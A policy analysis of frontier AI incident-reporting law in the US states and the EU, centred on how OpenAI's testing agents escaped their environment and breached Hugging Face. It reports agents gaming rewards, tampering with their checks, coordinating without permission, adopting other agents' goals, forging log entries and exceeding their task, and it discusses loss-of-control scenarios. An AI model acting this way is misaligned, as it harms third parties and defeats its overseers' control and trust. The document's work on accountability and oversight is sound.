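California and the European Union already require frontier developers to report certain serious incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. The state laws cover very little of what has gone wrong so far. Fischer and Presta found in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that no case of an AI agent breaking out of its test environment had clearly met the states' definition of a reportable incident. None of the four laws requires an independent investigation.

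Companies have largely decided for themselves what to disclose and when. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an OpenAI agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and it did so by emailing a general public inbox. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside lab's test. According to Fischer and Presta, Google told the public almost two months later, when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

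### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, was the first of the state laws. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York and Illinois took over its main definitions in 2026. New York did so in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final version of the state's RAISE Act, and Illinois in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In all three states, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

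- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real. This means that a single incident, such as an unsupervised cyberattack by a model, kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
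- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

Only the last of these can apply before serious harm has happened. A case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 shows what this can leave out. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. Nobody was hurt, the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, and Hoefer mentions no attempt to deceive Anthropic. California's law therefore does not seem to have required a report, though Anthropic told the government anyway.

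The EU AI Act instead uses the term "serious incident". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote the definition, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. It includes a single death but excludes near misses. The European Commission has advised that cybersecurity breaches also count, but its guidance is not binding. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, but Fischer and Presta think it unclear whether the law required this.

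| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Since August 2025 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed or used in the state | The same as California | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models |
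| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | "Without undue delay" |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Are reports public? | No, but a yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | No, but a yearly summary from 2028 | No, but a yearly summary from 2029 | No duty to publish |
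| Must anyone investigate? | No, but the state must review reports | No, but the state must review reports | No, but the state must review reports | No, but the AI Office may |
| Maximum fine for not reporting | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets firmer deadlines. Signatories promise to file a first report within two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

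### Late discoveries and small fines

A short reporting deadline helps only if the company notices the incident. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. According to Hoefer, the police complained of a delay of about two months. Nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a 72-hour rule would have made little difference. Automatic monitoring also misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents.

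In all three states, the fines apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, and are small for companies of that size. A company just above the threshold takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. The maximum EU fine for the same company would be at least fifteen times as high. Like the state fines, the £20 a day that Parliament set for opening a railway without permission was minor for a main line. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents under the state laws, but face no fine for failing to.

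The threshold of 10²⁶ operations also leaves gaps. It measures the computing used in training, so a more efficient method could produce an equally capable model that falls below it. A large model might misbehave partway through training, before it reaches the threshold. California encourages companies to report incidents with smaller models but does not require it.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) make a broader case against using computing power to judge risk. They would look instead at how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can operate. They cite University of Toronto work from June 2026 showing that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. The original developer of such a model may never learn what it did. They want reporting duties to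 cover everyone who builds on or deploys a model. This would catch more incidents, but officials would have many more companies to supervise.

### Does anyone approve a model before release?

None of the four laws requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, so developers face nothing like the inspection of a new passenger railway. In California, a developer must publish a report on a new frontier model, but can do so on the day of release. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The state has no power to delay the release if the summaries are alarming.

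New York and Illinois come slightly closer. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of running the law. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not whether the model is safe. It is more like the notice that railway companies had to give under the 1840 Act than the inspection that could delay them after 1842.

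The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but does not approve models first.

In practice, the US government may already be doing something close to approval. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress in early December that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A statute would give companies a published test to meet, in place of an informal arrangement that can change from one release to the next.

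### The White House's demand

No US federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the ordinary business rules that sometimes apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Every state requires companies to notify people whose personal data they have exposed. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about safety. A company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may fall under none of these rules, because no investor or customer has lost anything.

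In late September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that committed them to four layers of controls and audits. President Trump then set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Stan noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) that the task force had no statutory authority.

Anthropic's visa applications led to the task force's first action. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the task force gave Emil Michael, a senior defence official, the job of designing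 a way for companies to tell the government about hacks and similar incidents.

Three federal agencies followed a day later with voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The agencies were the standards institute NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA). Hoefer explains that the practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. The visa applications appear to fit this definition, though they fall outside California's.

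The agencies excluded cases in which an agent misbehaves mainly because of an outsider's hidden instructions, but included near misses that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Companies can share reports of control incidents and near misses with the three agencies. The practices also call for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agent did, a root-cause analysis, and stronger controls before the system runs again.

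These practices are much closer to what an accident investigator would need than anything in the state laws, but companies can ignore them. California could make voluntary federal guidance binding on companies that opt in. SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A company that chose this route would break California law if it then failed to meet the federal standard.

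### GovAI's proposed repairs

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, made seven recommendations to governments. The table lists them beside existing measures that partly meet them.

| Gap | GovAI's proposed repair | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses go unreported | Make companies report them | Voluntary reports to NIST, the NSA and CISA |
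| Incidents in training, testing and internal use may escape the rules | Cover all three | Large developers must send states regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Companies can investigate themselves | Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | The EU's AI Office may investigate |
| It may be unclear whose agent caused an incident | Require more reliable identification of agents | No requirement in the state laws |
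| Evidence may disappear | Specify which data developers must keep | Voluntary federal advice on logs |
| Companies fear the consequences of being frank | Try out "safe harbor" protection for early, candid reports | The task force has urged agencies to limit liability |
| Nobody checks that companies fix the problem or share the lesson | Require a plan, follow it up and spread the lessons | New York may make rules on information after an incident |

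Near misses are the most important addition, because under the states' definitions almost everything that has happened so far is a near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts every near miss as an incident, which would cover the visa applications and many trivial events. Sidhu and colleagues warn that companies' monitoring systems already produce so many alerts that staff struggle to check them. A workable rule would need a threshold, perhaps the federal one, which is that an agent gets past a control.

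California, New York and Illinois all cover incidents involving internal use, and their reporting forms must ask about it. Such incidents escape the reporting requirement because they have not killed or injured anyone or caused enormous damage. Adding the words "internal use" to the definition would therefore achieve little unless legislators also lowered the threshold for harm.

Keeping data matters more for AI agents than it did for trains. Tyler could compare witnesses' clocks after the Clayton Tunnel collision, but an agent may leave no evidence except its logs and written reasoning. When companies redact a document before publishing it, California requires them to keep the full version for five years, but it has no similar rule for records of what a model did before an incident.

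Protection for candid reports is harder to design. A good report identifies which safeguard failed and when engineers knew, and Hoefer points out that a prosecutor or someone suing the company would want the same information. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Limiting regulatory liability would not stop an injured person from suing, and it could let a careless company escape punishment by reporting quickly. Any protection should therefore probably cover the report but not the conduct it describes.

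New York could require companies to report what they changed after a critical safety incident without passing a new Act. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, which gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The Act specifically allows that office to consider requiring more information after a critical safety incident. This could include an explanation of what the company had changed, as already happens with RAIB's recommendations on British railways. But the office could not use that power to classify a near miss as a critical safety incident, because the Act itself defines the term.

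### Trust but verify

*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), explains why California chose a law as light as SB 53. AI changes so fast that an early rule may entrench the wrong policy, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to avoid both dangers by letting companies design their own safety practices and requiring them to disclose evidence about those practices. Public bodies then check what the companies say. The report argues that the results will depend on decisions the state has yet to make, including how detailed companies' safety plans must be and how officials sort incident reports.

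SB 53 provides only weak means of checking incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services must review each report, but the initial form covers only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The law gives the office no power to inspect a developer's systems or question its engineers, whereas British inspecting officers could inspect railways and question their staff after 1871. The Attorney General can sue over a missing or misleading report, but someone must first have reason to suspect a problem.

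That suspicion could come from a member of the public, who can also report incidents to the state, or from an employee. California bars developers from punishing staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Employees' reports are especially important because AI incidents leave no outside record comparable to the death certificates that Farr used.

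From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have followed the law's rules on safety plans and disclosure. A developer cannot make payment depend on the result, and must publish the auditor's report with any permitted redactions. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors. New York's law contains no audit requirement, although Matias and Zhang list regular audits among its provisions.

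An annual audit is a poor substitute for an accident investigation. The Illinois audit covers the section of the law on safety plans and disclosure, not the separate section that requires developers to report incidents. An auditor might find a weak procedure before it causes an incident, but has no duty to work out what went wrong after one.

### A permanent investigator

In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. Companies would have to report incidents, and anyone else, including the public, could report them voluntarily. Such an agency could compare incidents at different companies, which the companies cannot easily do themselves, and recommend a remedy to all of them.

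Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that recent failures in testing came from faulty test environments, which cybersecurity standards several years old could have prevented, and that Congress could plausibly set up a reporting system. If this is right, such an agency could often find the cause of an incident without solving any deep problem about how AI models behave. But existing cybersecurity bodies could enforce those standards, so a new agency may not be necessary. The case for a specialist agency is stronger for incidents where the test environment worked as designed and the agent still found a way round it.

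Another option is to place resident examiners inside the companies, as American bank regulators do at the largest banks. An examiner could see near misses that the company had not reported, and could ask about a risky test before it started. The Board of Trade did something similar on a smaller scale when it regularly visited the Forth Bridge during construction.

Either plan would be expensive, because people who understand frontier models can earn high salaries at the companies they would be investigating. New York and Illinois have partly addressed the funding problem by charging large developers for the cost of administering their laws. Finding people who will stay independent may be harder. One person who helped write the Carnegie report has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic. Resident examiners would be especially tempted,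 since they would work beside potential employers every day. The same problem arose in railway inspection, when railway companies repeatedly made offers to Captain Coddington.

Companies would also object to showing outsiders their unreleased models and security weaknesses, a serious concern because a thief or a hostile state could use the same details. The Illinois law limits this risk. It gives auditors access to unredacted material but lets the developer require them to read it on the premises and restrict copying and note-taking. Investigators could work the same way and publish their findings without the sensitive details. Under the state laws, other developers would see only anonymised yearly summaries of incident reports, which may reveal very little when there are few incidents.

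Delay is a stronger objection to an investigation agency than to resident examiners. If the agency's full reports took as long as RAIB's, a developer might replace the model involved before the report was published, so the agency would need to send urgent warnings to other developers within days. Resident examiners would already have access when something went wrong, so they could start work at once. They would delay releases only if a law gave them the power to stop one.

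## What did the inquiries into the Hugging Face breach find and leave out?

Within seven weeks of the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI and the outside researchers it had invited explained in detail how OpenAI's agents had behaved, but they did not explain why staff who saw warnings let the testing continue. Public officials can demand an answer, but by early November they had added little to the public record.

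### What happened

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, using ExploitGym, a test that asks an agent to find and use a weakness in a particular program. OpenAI ran the agents in an environment it believed was closed and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for more than 18 million developers. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

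OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained passwords, keys, some internal data and four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

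When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to its agents' activity. OpenAI connected that activity with the breach on 20 July and said so publicly a day later.

### Who investigated

| Investigator | Who started the inquiry | What it could see | Could it compel evidence? | What it published in 2026 |
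|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, with outside forensic specialists | Hugging Face | Its own systems | No | A notice on 16 July and a technical timeline on 29 July |
| OpenAI, with the security firm CrowdStrike | OpenAI | OpenAI's records, models and staff | Only from its own staff | A notice on 21 July, a conference talk on 5 August and a report on 26 August |
| METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks | OpenAI | Data and staff that OpenAI made available | No | A report on 26 August |
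| A Senate subcommittee | Its chairman, Josh Hawley, on 10 September | Testimony and published reports | Yes, but it only invited OpenAI's chief executive | A public hearing on 30 September |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The FTC, in the summer | Whatever its subpoenas produce | Yes | No findings by early November |
| State attorneys general | Each attorney general, from August | Whatever their subpoenas produce | Yes | Announcements and demands, but no findings by early November |

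CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's main findings, but it was working for OpenAI's lawyers. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists the sources of nearly all public knowledge of the breach: OpenAI's report and conference talk, Hugging Face's timeline, and the report by METR and Redwood. The list includes no report by CrowdStrike.

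Hawley's inquiry got little further. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that OpenAI answered his opening letter by pointing to the investigation it had already published. Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then declined to appear at the hearing. METR's president testified, but mostly about what METR had published a month earlier.

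The FTC and the states can go further. The FTC confirmed its investigation on 30 September, and CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that the investigation began in the summer. By 15 October the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Washenko's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (2026). It also plans to seek information from METR.

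The broadest published demand is the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), announced on 24 August. Its 16 requests cover how OpenAI discovered the breach, the safety measures in the test, everyone's losses, and any other time an OpenAI agent entered a system without permission. California's attorney general has also issued a subpoena. He has a binding 2025 agreement in which OpenAI made security commitments in return for approval of its restructuring, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

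These are law enforcement inquiries. Alabama's is mainly about whether OpenAI broke a statute against deceptive trade practices. The state could settle the case without publishing an explanation that another developer could use.

### What the invited investigators could see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms of the METR and Redwood inquiry in unusual detail. They agreed seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI chose the dates they would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from their report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They wrote that, apart from the removals they flagged in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

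The three investigators first spent two days at OpenAI with about 285 transcripts, which are records of an agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts. To see what was still missing, they took 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

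Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so three people could not read them all in six days. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose, although they saw no instance of it.

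Some of the evidence was unreliable because agents had planted false entries in at least 7 per cent of the transcripts. The entries investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to spot.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The two reports published on 26 August gave different motives for the breach. OpenAI wrote that the agents were cheating by looking for the test's solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Greenblatt (2026) points out that within four hours the agents had a method of producing the required answers, days before they entered Hugging Face. But they expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained in the wrong way, and they hoped to find out how to make it accept theirs.

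OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted those answers and passed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published the same day, acknowledges this but still calls the search for solutions a primary driver. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the solutions better would not have prevented the attack.

The reports agree on much of the rest. OpenAI named four patterns in the models' behaviour: cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and taking on goals from other agents. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack.

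Impossible tasks seem to have started much of this. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, but those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. The agents had no acceptable way to give up, and OpenAI had allowed some of them far more effort than its products permit.

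OpenAI reviewed earlier training and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by tampering with the systems around them. This tampering became more common during at least one training run that contributed to the research model.

OpenAI also admitted that it had not protected these internal tests as it protects its products. Its automatic monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on the tests. OpenAI calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what to look for after studying the incident closely, so the result is weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar one.

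### The warnings

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to agents taking ExploitGym and advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day. The leaders handling the incident had not understood that the agents were communicating or why it mattered, although other OpenAI staff had seen it in May and June.

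Nguyen and colleagues count 64 days from the first warning to 29 July, when OpenAI shut down the last copy of the research model, but OpenAI had begun stopping the tests by 20 July, after 55 days. They also link 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to the June alert. Those figures describe a second message board, which the agents set up on 8 July, so linking them to the June alert makes the decision to carry on look worse than it was. Even so, the June alert concerned the same test and the same kind of behaviour.

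OpenAI conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Its report does not explain what the team did with its observation in May or why the staff on call thought the test could continue in June. The company said it was still reviewing how it had handled the warnings. No outsider has published a check of that handling, because METR and Redwood agreed to leave out OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned remedies, and because the May warning came a month before the period they could examine.

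OpenAI's promised changes address the right weakness. The company will monitor the written reasoning of its stronger models in all training and testing that involves software tools. After a severe alert, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the staff on call in June would have needed such evidence to let the test continue. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a test, stronger barriers around its research systems, and training that rewards a model for stopping when a task is broken. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

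### What OpenAI kept back

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly filled this gap by reporting that OpenAI told each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that it would fail if it did anything else. So the agents were not simply following a careless order.

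Forlini also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's, which included lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI cited trade secrets when it limited METR and Redwood to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The missing training details matter because OpenAI itself thinks training contributed to the behaviour. METR and Redwood had also agreed not to investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

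### Does "rogue" let managers off?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that calling the agents "rogue" or "misaligned" draws attention away from the people who ran the test. They say managers set the goals, loosened the rules and restarted the work after a serious compromise, and that the law can hold a company responsible for these ordinary failures. They warn that an investigator who starts by asking why the model misbehaved may end up "building the company's defense for it".

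OpenAI's follow-up tests give this argument some support. The models' tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. Managers had chosen to test the models without those protections.

But better management of the test would not explain why the agents attacked another company once they could. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task but joined in anyway, usually because they expected it to help the group, though a few refused. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. Developers need to understand this behaviour because they will use similar models where the safeguards are different. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot"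 when giving her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

Both explanations involve the models' training, in which people at OpenAI designed the tasks and rewards that encouraged the behaviour. An inquiry could hold the managers responsible for those choices and also study what the models learned from the training. Tyler's report on Clayton Tunnel dealt with both the company's system and the signalmen's mistakes.

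Courts might not need to settle the argument. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told Hawley's subcommittee that criminal laws requiring proof of human intent are a poor fit for autonomous systems. He urged senators to consider strict liability, under which a company pays for certain kinds of harm even if no one was at fault. That would compensate victims, but a company could pay without finding out what had gone wrong.

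### Other companies come forward

Within weeks of the breach, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Google's disclosure about Gemini and Anthropic's disclosure about the visa applications followed in the autumn. OpenAI said incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing firm Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Nguyen and colleagues count at least a dozen further security incidents involving OpenAI.

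METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left a test environment or faked results. These disclosures don't show whether such incidents are becoming more common, because developers have also started looking harder for them. OpenAI, for example, searched millions of past runs after the breach. At the hearing, Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents may never become public.

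According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR now wants outsiders to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with the right to run the models involved and study their training data. METR had neither right at OpenAI. The company had locked the research model away after the breach, so the investigators could not repeat the test the way Hutchinson had repeated the climb at Armagh.

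### The dismissed researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety.

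Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. The three said in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

A company needs rules on what its staff can share, especially about security weaknesses, and the public evidence does not show whether the three broke them. But METR depends on conversations with staff. Wijk and colleagues spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and credited their openness. After October, an employee in the same position might reasonably say less, or ask a lawyer first, even if OpenAI's account is correct.

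Wijk and colleagues at METR admitted that, while drafting and editing, they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future, though they stood by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have had to worry about future invitations.

Compulsory powers also create a problem for staff. Alabama's subpoena orders OpenAI to identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of its model testing. The names would help the state find useful witnesses, but OpenAI would have to draw up a list of its internal critics.

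### Compared with a Board of Trade inquiry

The table compares the inquiries with a Board of Trade investigation after the 1871 Act.

| Feature | Board of Trade inquiry | Hugging Face inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the investigator | The Board | OpenAI chose METR and Redwood; public bodies opened separate inquiries |
| Scope | The accident and the company's way of working | OpenAI set the dates and agreed seven questions with METR and Redwood |
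| Access | The officer examined the site | METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days on data it supplied |
| Witnesses and papers | The officer could summon managers and staff and require documents | METR and Redwood could only ask; the FTC and the states can compel |
| Control over publication | The Board had to publish the report | OpenAI could redact the METR and Redwood report |
| Time taken | 33 days for Abbots Ripton | 36 days from OpenAI's announcement to the two main reports |
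| Remedies | The officer recommended them, and the company could refuse | OpenAI wrote its own, and METR and Redwood did not assess them |

The modern inquiries were about as fast as the railway ones and had far better records of what happened. Tyler depended on witnesses at Clayton Tunnel, while METR and Redwood could read what most of the agents had done and the reasoning they wrote at the time. Hugging Face also published evidence from its own systems, which OpenAI did not control, whereas railway passengers could rarely give an inspector evidence as useful.

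Legally, METR and Redwood resembled an inspecting officer before 1871, who relied on the railway company's goodwill. OpenAI shared its transcripts generously but kept its own decisions outside the inquiry.

The court of inquiry into Abbots Ripton heard from both railway workers and senior managers, and so exposed a warning that had not reached the company's senior managers. OpenAI's staff saw agents exchanging messages weeks before its leaders understood what was happening. Nobody outside OpenAI has yet published an account based on questioning both its staff and its leaders.

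## Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

Frontier AI partly meets five of the seven conditions for learning from accidents. It fails the other two because developers can still keep many incidents to themselves and a remedy that works on one model may not work on the next.

| Condition | Verdict, December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents are frequent but survivable | Partly met | Incidents are frequent and have been small so far, but nobody can rule out one too large to recover from |
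| Companies cannot easily hide accidents | Not met | Most of the evidence is in the developers' own logs |
| Someone can trace the cause | Partly met | Investigators can usually establish what an agent did, but often not why |
| The investigator is expert and independent, and has access | Partly met | Outside experts get in only on terms the developer accepts |
| Someone publishes the findings | Partly met | Detailed reports are public, but mostly because companies chose to release them |
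| Remedies work elsewhere and stay valid | Not met | Developers replace models within months, and changes in training often carry over badly |
| Someone has a motive or a duty to act | Partly met | Embarrassment has led to changes, but few officials can order one |

### Could we survive the worst accident?

AI agents misbehave often enough for people to study the incidents. METR's 44 cases came from a single report in May 2026. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models for that report. Nobody has reported an injury from any of the breakouts disclosed since. It is harder to judge how bad an accident could get.

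Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think society will have time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of their joint work, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". Before a new ability changes the economy, companies have to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. If AI spreads that slowly, small failures should come before large ones, and people can correct them along the way.

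For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, gives the example of computer worms, which caused billions of dollars of damage. Software companies responded by improving browsers and operating systems, paying people to report weaknesses and getting better at distributing fixes. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the process was painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Their companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that institutions should react nimbly to effects they cannot foresee instead of trying to prevent all harm.

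*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. A capable system with harmful goals might copy itself to servers around the world, gather money and influence, and resist attempts to stop it. Railways never faced an accident like that. The damage from the Armagh disaster did not spread beyond one hillside, so inspectors could examine the wreckage and Parliament could change the law.

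The two sides disagree partly about whether slow adoption limits the danger. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that it does not limit deliberate misuse, because an attacker can use a new model without waiting for companies to reorganise. They rely on slow adoption for their forecast about jobs, and on resilience to deal with misuse. Slow adoption also does not protect against accidents inside a developer. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released to anyone.

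So the optimistic case depends on resilience, which works if the people affected can still respond. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls incident response "necessary and important", particularly when prevention is difficult. But the aims of incident response include absorbing a shock and recovering from it, and neither is possible after an irreversible loss of control.

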